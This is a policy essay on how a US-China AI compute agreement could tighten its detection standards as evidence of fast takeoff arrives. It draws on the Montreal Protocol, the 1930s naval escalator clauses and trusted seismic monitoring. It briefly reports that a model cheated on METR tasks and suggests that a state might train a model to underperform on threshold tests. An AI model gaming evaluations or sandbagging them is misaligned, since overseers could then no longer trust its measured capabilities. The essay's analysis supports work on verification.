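### The three standards over two periods

Extending the earlier example to two periods can show how much the delay matters. In the original, a government chose once between a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of detection, and the 80% standard had a largest regret of 13 units. In the extended version, the agreement has two equal periods, each with half the burden and half the expected harm, and governments learn after the first period whether a lead would be decisive.

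If they can change the standard without delay, they choose the right one for the second period, and only the first period adds regret. Starting at 80% then has a regret of 2.4 if a lead is not decisive and 6.5 if it is, so the largest regret falls from 13 to 6.5.

Loosening a standard can be quick because inspectors can make fewer visits, but tightening it may require new hardware. If building the hardware takes a whole period, a government that started at 80% is still at 80% in the second period, and its regret in the decisive case goes back to 13.

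| Starting standard | Regret if not decisive | Regret if decisive, tightening at once | Regret if decisive, tightening takes a whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 33.5 | 67 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 95% | 10.6 | 0 | 0 |

If tightening is slow, the government minimises its largest regret by starting at the 95% standard, because it can still relax quickly if a lead turns out not to be decisive. A government that maximises expected value should also become more cautious. If tightening takes a whole period, starting at the 50% standard is best only when the probability of a decisive lead is below about 4%, instead of 8%.

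This advice assumes that the government can recover the burden of a strict standard by relaxing it later. But part of the 25-unit burden of the 95% standard is the secrets that inspectors learn, which relaxing the standard can't undo. If the government loses all 25 units as soon as the inspectors arrive, starting at 95% has a regret of 21.2 when a lead is not decisive, however quickly the government relaxes. Starting at 80% would then be better, because its largest regret is 13.

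In the same example, if relaxing the standard does recover the cost, a government with hardware ready for the 95% standard can start at 80% and limit its regret to 6.5. Without the hardware, the lowest limit it can achieve is 10.6. By the least-regret rule, having the hardware ready is therefore worth up to 4.1 units, even if the government never uses it.

All of this assumes that governments can find out safely whether a lead would be decisive, perhaps from tests of how much AI speeds up AI research. If they find out because somebody has just gained a decisive lead, they may have no second period in which to adjust.

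### What it would take to keep the choice open

The direct cost of preparation looks modest. Petrie and Aarne suggest a research programme of $10 million to $100 million outside the chip companies. Their rough guess is that raising the cost of computing by more than 1% or 2% would ordinarily be a significant burden, though developers might accept 20% with high-level support. CNAS noted that governments could wait to use the mechanisms after they were built into chips. Money is also more useful early, since Scher and Thiergart point out that some verification methods have steps that must be done in sequence, and there may not be time for them after a crisis has begun.

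Governments that wait could also lose the chance to impose verification hardware. Ansari argues that they can impose it only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily in its own chip factories, and production might become less concentrated in about the time it takes to develop and deploy the hardware.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal may prove excessive or take too long to help. Someone who expects a fast takeoff within three years would do better to spend the money on inspectors, whistleblower programmes and devices outside the chip. The option also carries political risk, because a later government could abuse a lock more easily if chips already contained one. Hardware that only supplies evidence would avoid most of that danger, but it would lose the protection that built-in limits offer against a sudden breakout.

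The US Congress is considering a much smaller step, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they should not. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

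In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that a House committee passed in March for giving the government up to a year to impose the requirement, and for allowing "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, instead of random ones. The requirement applies to chips abroad, so it might help Washington find smuggled chips, but it would give Beijing no evidence about American data centres.

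## The Montreal Protocol: requirements that tighten as evidence comes in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lets its members tighten their obligations without ratifying a new treaty each time, which makes it the obvious model for an adaptive standard. It protects the ozone layer by limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which are used to put out fires. When governments signed it, nobody knew how far they would have to cut. They first agreed to halve CFC consumption by 1998, and by the end of 1992 they had agreed to end it by 1996.

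The Montreal Protocol set limits on chemicals, not requirements for detecting violations. Members report their own production and trade up to nine months after the end of each year, and the treaty provides for no inspections. An AI agreement could borrow the Protocol's procedure for changing limits, but would use it to change detection requirements.

### How the ozone limits changed

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) scheduled two cuts in CFCs, of 20% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The second would go ahead unless members voted to stop it, which required two-thirds of those voting, who also had to represent two-thirds of the members' consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore ensure that it went ahead.

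Members had to agree on any cuts beyond those in the schedule. From 1990, and at least every four years after that, they had to review the limits with the help of expert panels. They could then change the amounts and dates for chemicals already on the list, which the treaty calls an adjustment. If they could not reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided that they accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the listed chemicals. An adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. To add a chemical, members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

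| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs from the 1986 level | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | – | – |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | September 1993 | June 1994 |

By the London meeting, scientific, industrial and government committees had accepted that halving CFCs would not save the ozone layer, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Many developed countries were also well ahead of schedule. At Copenhagen, the chairman of the expert panels said that ozone loss was significantly more serious than in 1990, but that the phase-out was about three years ahead of the London schedule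 and much cheaper than experts had estimated in 1989, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). Members adopted the Copenhagen changes by consensus, so they did not need the majority rule, though the rule may have discouraged governments from holding out.

Governments had to agree to each of these tightenings. The reviews took place on schedule, but ozone measurements did not change the limits automatically.

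### Why governments accepted the cuts

The benefits of banning CFCs far exceeded the costs, in large part because substitutes were available or likely, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019). Some industrialised countries began phasing them out before the treaty required it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone.

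The treaty gave countries that might have stayed out reasons to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

Tightening was harder where these conditions were weaker. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, may have caused 5% to 10% of recent ozone loss, but negotiators could not agree before the Copenhagen meeting whether to phase it out, freeze it or wait for more research. They settled on a freeze from 1995, with exemptions for quarantine and shipping. Many developing countries insisted that new rules not apply to them automatically, so the Copenhagen *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* provided that tightening beyond the London cuts would apply to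 them only after a later review.

The Montreal Protocol's most helpful condition was that a country making CFCs in secret gained some money but no power over other countries. An AI agreement would lack that condition. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone had been making one of the banned CFCs for about five years, and others later traced much of the emissions to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer continued to recover. If a secret AI lead can be decisive, other countries could not count on recovering from five years of undetected cheating.

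The nearest equivalent to a substitute chemical would be a way of verifying compliance that reveals few secrets. With such a method ready, moving to a stricter standard would be much easier for both states.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose the two states with the computation cap start by requiring an 80% chance of detecting a covert run of 10²⁶ FLOP in time, and agree to raise this to 95% if evidence suggests that a secret lead could be decisive. They first need an indicator of how decisive such a lead could be.

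How much AI speeds up AI research is the indicator most directly relevant to takeoff, but it is hard to measure. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since, but the result is still a reason not to rely on developers' own impressions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to an attempt to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding agents at work, which METR labels exploratory. Research may also speed up less than coding does, because experiments still need chips.

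METR is better known for measuring how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert needs for it. Outsiders can run such tests on any released model, but by 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

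OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's June 2026 estimate of the length of tasks the model can complete as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. If a treaty had set its threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the scoring rule. If that length doubles every six months, the range from 11 to 270 hours covers more than two years of progress.

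Training computation is easier to record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests lowering a computation threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. If a new model needed only a third as much, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The cap would still correspond to roughly the same capability, and inspectors could look for smaller sites. But the adjustment would not show whether a lead at that capability was decisive, and it would not account for any method that a developer kept secret.

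The stock of AI chips is perhaps the easiest of the four to estimate from outside, using sales records and factory output. In the "agreement clock" model, the response window shrinks because this stock grows. Gan had to assume a growth rate, but a treaty could use an actual count. That count would not cover algorithms. Scher and colleagues also point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which are the hardest part of the stock to count.

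The two states could base small scheduled increases in monitoring on the chip stock, much as the Montreal Protocol scheduled its first cuts, and base a larger step on evidence about research speed.

### Setting the threshold in time

Governments would probably disagree about the evidence if they waited until it arrived to judge it. In the earlier three-standard example, a government that goes by expected value prefers the 95% standard once it thinks a decisive lead is more than 56% likely. A government that starts at 30% needs evidence about three times as likely to appear if leads are decisive as if they are not, while one that starts at 3% needs evidence about 41 times as likely. The same test result could easily persuade the first government and not the second, so they would do better to set the threshold beforehand.

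The threshold must also leave time to respond. If the indicator doubles every D months, tightening takes L months, and a lead becomes decisive when the indicator reaches X, the agreement has to react at

X / 2^(L/D)

Suppose a lead becomes decisive once AI makes research ten times faster, and the speed-up doubles every six months. If testing, certification and bringing in more inspectors take six months in total, the threshold for tightening requirements must be a fivefold speed-up. If they take a year, it must be 2.5-fold.

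The ozone treaty is slower than that. Its panels must convene at least a year before each assessment, and adjustments normally take effect six months after notice, so a full cycle lasts at least 18 months. At that pace, the threshold for tightening an AI standard would be a 1.25-fold speed-up in research, which would be very hard to distinguish from measurement error. If the stricter standard depended on new chips with built-in verification, it would have to be triggered before AI sped up research at all, because those chips would take at least 3.7 years to displace older ones. An adaptive standard can therefore rely only on equipment that governments have already built.

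Nobody knows whether the tenfold figure is right, so the argument about decisive leads recurs as an argument about X. This argument may be easier to settle, because a government that expects slow progress can accept a threshold it does not think AI will reach soon, like Peter and Paul in Savage's betting example.

### The step, the finding and a refusal

In the three-standard example, raising the standard from 80% to 95% roughly triples the burden, from 8 units to 25. If the alarm turns out to be false, some of the secrets inspectors learn will stay exposed. A smaller first step, such as doubling visits for three months, would limit the damage.

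MIRI's draft treaty lets the head of its technical body immediately tighten three requirements if waiting would create a security risk. These are the training limits, the size of cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of banned research. Any change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval.

Somebody also has to certify that the indicator has crossed the threshold. Under the ozone treaty, experts report to governments, which then decide. If the experts' finding changed the standard automatically, the two governments would fight over who sat on the panel. They might fight less if the panel only had to answer a narrow question, such as whether the result of a named test, scored by a rule fixed in advance, was above a certain number. Finding people whose evidence both rivals trust is a separate problem,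 which took the nuclear powers decades to solve.

Majority voting does not help an agreement between two states, because a two-thirds majority would require both. They could copy the cut that the Montreal Protocol scheduled for 1998, which was to take effect unless enough members voted to stop it. Once the panel certified that a threshold had been crossed, the stricter standard would apply until both governments agreed to suspend it, so neither could block it alone.

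One government could still refuse to let the extra inspectors in. The other could respond by cutting off that government's supply of chips, much like the ozone treaty's trade ban, or by dropping some of its own limits, as the naval treaties of the 1930s allowed. Cutting off chips would have less effect on a country that makes its own. Aarne and Petrie note that nothing would stop such a country from starting to make chips without verification hardware, at a capability level where that hardware had previously been required. They conclude that governments would have to renegotiate thresholds continually.

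### Company promises and thresholds in law

AI companies already use triggers in their safety frameworks, in the form of "if-then" commitments. A company promises to strengthen its safeguards before going further if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, sets its critical level for self-improvement at a superhuman research agent. Its later sign is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A treaty with a six-month response window could not wait for that later sign.

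These commitments show that developers can write down specific triggers. But the company that makes a commitment usually also runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework, so a rival state would have little reason to rely on the commitment.

Some laws let officials change a threshold without returning to the legislature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three examples that concern thresholds for training computation. The European Union's AI Act gives the task to the EU AI Office, President Biden's 2023 executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce, and a Californian bill, SB 1047, would have given it to a state agency. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so only the European example is in force.

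| Arrangement | Who judges the evidence | Who decides on the change | What an unwilling party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Expert panels | All members, by qualified majority if necessary | Withdraw after four years, with a year's notice |
| Company framework | The company | The company | Rewrite the framework |
| EU AI Act | Officials | Officials | Go to court or leave the market |
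| MIRI's draft treaty | Its technical body | The body's head for 30 days, then both leading powers | Veto any extension |

Officials can raise or lower a legal threshold because the companies it covers are subject to the law whether or not they agree. No one has that kind of legal authority over the United States and China, so a treaty can let its technical body change thresholds only as long as both governments tolerate the results.

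### Finke's four criteria

The most careful study of triggers in an AI treaty, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), examines when signatories should loosen the treaty by raising a cap on training computation. Finke reviewed the termination clauses of major arms-control and environmental treaties, including the ozone agreements, and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

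He proposes four criteria for a good condition:

- Accuracy: it reflects whether the risk has really fallen, even when people try to game it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell without ambiguity when it has been met.
- Sovereignty: it leaves a government that changes its mind a plausible way out.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke judges conditions for relaxing an agreement by accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. No condition does well on all of these criteria. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, and he rates progress in safety research and social preparedness high on accuracy but low on precedent. He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions in that time, they may extend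 the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The criteria are also useful for tightening, but the ranking should probably change. A developer that wants a looser cap has a reason to produce evidence that its models are safe. A developer whose results would bring in more inspectors has a reason to keep them quiet, so verifiability matters more. Tightening also needs a fifth criterion, warning time. If evidence for relaxing a cap arrives a year late, the world loses a year of benefits. If evidence for tightening arrives a year late, it may be useless. Judged in this way, the four indicators come out roughly as follows:

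| Indicator | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Length of tasks | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Computation needed for a given performance | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Stock of AI chips | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |

The grades are debatable, but the most accurate indicator is also the hardest for a rival to check, because it requires access to the leading companies' laboratories.

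Finke's idea of working out the conditions later is poorly suited to a standard that starts loose. In his proposal the cap is already in force, so a delay leaves the world more cautious than it may need to be. If two states adopted a loose standard and agreed to decide later what would tighten it, a delay would leave them less protected. They could avoid this by starting with a strict standard and using Finke's procedure to relax it, if both would sign on those terms.

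### Evidence that is late, hidden or blocked

Later cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals still helped, even though the treaty came late. In Copenhagen, UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, complained that the world would suffer for decades because of the 14 years between the discovery of the problem and the treaty. With AI, evidence that leads are decisive might come from somebody gaining one, and tightening the rules after that might be too late.

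A trigger might leave little time to act. Gan's simulated takeoff lasts 18 months, as long as one full cycle of the ozone procedure. AI takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to cover the rest. On Gan's equations, a trigger set at a doubling of AI's effect on research productivity would go off after about 12 months, six months before the takeoff ends. If the takeoff lasted twice as long, the same trigger would leave eight or nine months. A sudden advance could leave less time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once.

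An agreement that works may also produce fewer warning signs, because if no legal model is improving, tests of legal models will show little change while a covert project moves ahead. An adaptive standard therefore suits Plan A, which lets legal models improve under a rising ceiling, better than MIRI's halt. Even under a halt, though, researchers might find new ways to speed up research with existing models.

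A state near the threshold might hide its results, delay its tests or train a model to do badly on them. The agreement could treat a missing or late result as if the threshold had been crossed. Developers well below the threshold would then want to report, so silence would suggest that a developer had something to hide. This rule doesn't work if a developer can fake a low score, so inspectors would need to choose the tests and run them on the models that the developer's own staff use. A follower might instead exaggerate the evidence to get its inspectors into the leader's laboratories. Finke similarly warns that someone who wanted to stop a cap from being relaxed might deliberately cause AI accidents.

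The leader will probably cross a research threshold first. It would then have to announce that its AI had become much more useful for research and admit more foreign inspectors, just when its secrets were most valuable. Developing countries had far less at stake in Copenhagen, yet many insisted on a review before further cuts applied to them. If the stricter standard stayed in force until both governments agreed to lift it, the leader could not veto the finding, but it could still withdraw. Under Finke's four-month notice period, a leader that gave notice as soon as the trigger was met would be free of inspectors before the six months in Gan's example ended.

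## The London naval treaties: clauses that took effect if a rival broke the limits

The London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 restricted warships, but each had an "escalator clause" that let the parties exceed the restrictions if a country outside the agreement built ships that threatened them. Governments could therefore accept the same limits even if they disagreed about whether to trust outsiders. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, responded to bad news by tightening their limits.

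### Cruisers in 1930

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan capped their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the end of 1936. France and Italy stayed out of the caps, which worried Britain. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the text of Article 21, which allowed a party to build more if new construction by a country outside the caps "materially affected" its security. The party judged the threat for itself and only had to tell the others how much it would add and why. The others could then increase their own tonnage proportionately.

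Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep five cruisers. Japan responded by keeping an old 3,120-ton cruiser, the Tsushima. Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, explained this in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. The Office of the Historian's list of the correspondence, *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom*, dates his note to 29 December, two days before the treaty expired. A party did not have to prove anything to invoke the clause, so it was easy to use and would have been easy to abuse. The main restraint was that the other parties could build more too.

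### Guns and tonnage in 1936

By 1936 Japan had decided to leave the treaty system. That March, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns.

Britain wanted smaller guns mainly to save money, according to the historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board, while American planners were suspicious of Japan. The compromise, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, was a 14-inch limit that would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Nobody had to find out what guns Japan was making, since silence would count as refusal. Japan declined on 27 March, according to Hansard, the British parliamentary record, for 7 April 1937.

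Japan's answer came too late for Britain, which had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. The Admiralty had expected Japan to refuse and hoped to use 16-inch guns, but Japanese diplomats would not confirm the refusal early. Britain therefore built five battleships with 14-inch guns. The United States, on a different schedule, still had time to fit larger guns to its North Carolina class.

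The tonnage limit did not rise automatically. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits, any party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the other parties what it planned and why, consult them, and wait three months.

### What the governments knew

Japan laid down the battleship Yamato on 4 November 1937. It carried nine 18.1-inch guns. C. Peter Chen of the World War II Database puts its displacement at about 65,000 tons, though other published figures range from 62,000 to 69,000. Japan was also building a sister ship, the Musashi.

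Foreign officers suspected something of the kind before work began. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew (1936), reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that naval attachés there thought a 50,000-ton battleship possible. His British colleague had told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. But the estimates did not improve steadily, as an essay on NavWeaps and warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024) show:

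| Date | American source | Estimated tonnage | Estimated guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Naval attaché in Tokyo | Designs of 45,000 to 55,000 | – |
| January 1938 | His successor | Considerably over 35,000 | 16-inch |
| November 1941 | Naval attaché in Tokyo | 40,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| October 1942 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | Analysts with aerial photographs | At least 60,000 | 18-inch |
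| August 1944 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | Probably not 18-inch |

Japan added to the confusion by calling the 46-centimetre guns "special type 40 cm". Even after the photographs, ship designers argued that a vessel large enough to carry such guns would be impractical.

On 5 February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for explicit assurances that reports of oversized ships were unfounded, and said they would otherwise resume their liberty of action. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that the reports were "persistent and cumulative", according to Hansard for 7 February 1938. Japan refused on 12 February, as Hansard for 14 February records. Before the refusal, a spokesman named Noda had complained that disclosure would bind Japan to limits on ship design that it had not accepted, while silence would give others a pretext to build, according to a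 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He had a point, but Japan was also concealing a 65,000-ton battleship.

### Invoking the clause without proof

Article 25 could be invoked only if a ship over the treaty limits existed or had at least been authorised. The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. Johnson wrote in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that France could not establish with certainty that there was one either.

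Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, wanted to use Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances, instead of Article 25. But Pierrepont Moffat noted in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* that Article 26 covered only the current year's building programme, while Article 25 would lift the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty's term.

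In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed getting around the problem by saying that Japan's refusal left the governments with "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain gave much the same reasons when it invoked the clause, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

This was a sensible way to treat a government that would not answer, and the reports were true. But the United States also had other reasons to want larger ships, which made it a poor judge of whether another country had broken the limit. Wright says the US Navy was already considering faster battleships by late 1937, and its first sketches, finished early in 1938, started at just over 49,000 tons.

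The three governments then argued about the new limit. Britain wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British thought even a high limit was better than none, and that France feared a building race in Europe. In May, Hull told Kennedy to offer either 45,000 tons or no limit at all.

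On 30 June 1938, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. Britain said it would stay within 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard for 30 June 1938. Germany signed a similar protocol that day, and Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

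### Whether the response came in time

The new limit took effect almost eight months after Japan laid down the Yamato. The United States built its Iowa class to that limit, but the first ship entered service in early 1943, 14 months after the Yamato. Britain laid down two battleships over the old limit in 1939 and never finished them. The Yamato was also about 45% heavier than the new limit, so the clause had only freed the parties to build ships smaller than the one Japan was building.

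The other treaty parties responded late to Japan's secret battleships and relied on a bad estimate of them, but this mattered little because the ships were not decisive. According to HistoryNet, neither ship fired its guns in combat until October 1944, and American aircraft sank both. The thesis *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* finds that American intelligence misjudged Japanese technology but accurately assessed Japanese industry, which was more important in a long war.

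### Contingent contracts

Negotiation researchers call such terms contingent contracts. Each party's obligations depend on a future event, so parties who disagree about the event can each accept a term that will require little of them if their forecasts are right. In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), David Lax and James Sebenius treat differences in forecasts as an opportunity for agreement.

Suppose a company will be worth $50 million if its new product succeeds and $10 million if it fails. The owner puts the chance of success at 80% and so values the company at $42 million. A buyer who puts the chance at 20% values the company at $18 million, so no fixed price will satisfy both. But the buyer could pay $8 million now and another $44 million if the product succeeds. The owner then expects to receive $43.2 million and the buyer expects to pay $16.8 million. Each expects to come out $1.2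 million ahead, so they can sign without agreeing on the product's chance of success.

In *Betting on the Future* (1999), Max Bazerman and James Gillespie set out three conditions for such contracts: both sides can observe the event, neither can secretly manipulate it, and the loser has to pay. In the example, a buyer who takes over the company might delay the product to avoid the second payment.

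The 1936 calibre clause depended on a diplomatic reply by a fixed date, which everyone could observe, while the tonnage clause depended on what was inside a guarded shipyard. Both were easy to enforce because they compensated a party by releasing it from the limits, which required nothing from Japan. A state that fell behind in AI could release itself from a treaty in the same way, but that would help only if it still had time to catch up.

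### A clause for AI

In the earlier example with three detection standards, the leader put the chance of a decisive lead at 3% and wanted the 50% standard, while the follower put it at 70% and wanted the 95% standard. Suppose a certain AI capability will appear if leads are going to be decisive, and only then, and that it will appear early enough for inspectors to act. Each government can then calculate its expected loss from a standard that rises to 95% when the capability appears:

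| Standard | Leader's expected loss | Follower's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 6.9 | 72.6 |
| 80% throughout | 10.0 | 36.2 |
| 95% throughout | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| 50%, rising to 95% | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| 80%, rising to 95% | 9.6 | 27.1 |

Both governments prefer the standard that rises from 50% to 95% over every fixed standard. The leader accepts heavy inspection in a situation it considers very unlikely, and the follower gets heavy inspection when it expects to need it.

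The clause might go like this:

> Both parties begin with the 50% standard. If an AI system, working without human help, finds a way within 30 days to halve the computation needed to train a reference model, and repeats this in three of four trials run by the joint technical body, both parties shall admit enough inspectors to meet the 95% standard within 60 days.

The MIRI draft assumes a threefold improvement each year, and at that rate the whole field would take about seven and a half months to halve that computation. A system that halved it in one month would be strong evidence of a fast takeoff, though success on a small reference model might not carry over to the largest ones. Choosing and scoring such a trigger raises the same problems as any adaptive standard.

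A harder problem arises if the leader expects the capability to appear but doubts that it would be decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions adopt technology slowly, so they could expect AI to become very good at research and still deny that this would give anyone decisive power. Suppose the leader agrees with them and puts the chance of the capability appearing at 60%, but the chance of a decisive lead still at 3%. Its expected loss from the rising standard is then 17 units instead of 4.9, and it would rather keep the 50% standard throughout.

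To suit that leader, the clause would have to name an event closer to what the two governments disagree about, such as AI that can disable a well-defended military network. But an event closer to decisive power would leave less time to respond. The clause works better when governments disagree about how fast AI research will go than when they disagree about what it will lead to.

### If the pessimist is right

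The main objection to a bet on whether a lead would be decisive is that a pessimist who wins may be unable to collect. A state with a decisive lead can turn inspectors away, and nobody can force it to admit them. Its promise to admit them is therefore enforceable mainly when the lead is not decisive and the follower does not need inspections.

Finke assumes that the parties to an AI treaty cannot shut down each other's computers. He argues that a great power would then comply mainly to protect its reputation, which is worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it. He considers it uncertain whether they would gain. A state with a decisive lead might not need the trade or the reputation.

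The follower can accept some risk that the clause will fail. With the figures above, it prefers a 50% standard that rises to 95% over a fixed 95% standard as long as it thinks the chance that the capability appears too late or the leader refuses inspection is below about 14%. If the standard starts at 80%, the follower can accept a chance of up to about 54%, because it is better protected if the clause fails. The leader would gain less from the clause with this higher starting standard, but would still do far better than with strict inspection from the start.

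Another solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after the world had ended, whereas Caplan can still collect if he is right.

Two states could arrange their bet in the same way. Suppose the leader gives the follower something worth 10 units now, and the follower must make a repayment if no lead has proved decisive by an agreed date. Ignoring interest, the leader expects to gain on average if the repayment is more than 10.3 units, and the follower expects to gain if it is less than 33, so they could agree on any amount in between. The repayment falls due only if ordinary diplomatic and economic pressure still works and can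 be used to enforce it.

But money would be poor compensation for a state that fears losing its independence. The leader would have to give the follower some form of protection, such as advanced chips or early access for inspectors. Chips would narrow the lead, as intended, but they could also supply a covert project that the leader fears. Early access for inspectors would bring back much of the burden that the leader had hoped to postpone. Plan A's proposal to put data centres where the other side can destroy them would also protect the follower in advance, provided that the leader cannot defend them by the time it matters.

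Governments could instead enforce the remedy through locks built into the chips, so that a large training run would need both governments' approval once the capability had appeared. The leader could then no longer escape the clause just by refusing to let inspectors in, although it could still use hidden chips that lacked the locks.

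## The seismic experts' group and AI testing: evidence that rivals both trust

A clause that brings in more inspectors when an AI system passes a test will not work if one government thinks the other rigged the test. Nuclear rivals had a similar problem with seismic records and dealt with it fairly well through the Group of Scientific Experts, seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. The group designed and tried out a seismic monitoring system long before governments began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI has several international scientific bodies, but none yet gives Washington and Beijing measurements of the most advanced models that both can check.

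### Testing the system before the treaty

The idea of a permanent group came from Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman of Sweden's defence research establishment. The Italian seismologist Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that, after a meeting in July 1973, the two decided that occasional gatherings of experts, like the 1958 conference, would achieve little. Sweden proposed the group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in July 1976. American, Indian and Japanese experts attended the first session. The Soviet Union joined within a year, and Chinese experts were taking part by 1986.

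The group's job was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse their data. Its first report, in 1978, proposed exchanging two kinds of data. Stations would routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. On request, they would also send the waveform, the full recording of how the ground moved. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic monitoring institute, describe three large trials:

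| Trial | Participation | Data exchanged | Analysis centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations, 37 countries | Brief measurements | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations, 34 countries | Measurements and waveforms | The same three and Canberra |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 133 stations, 60 countries by the end | Continuous waveforms from the main stations | Arlington |

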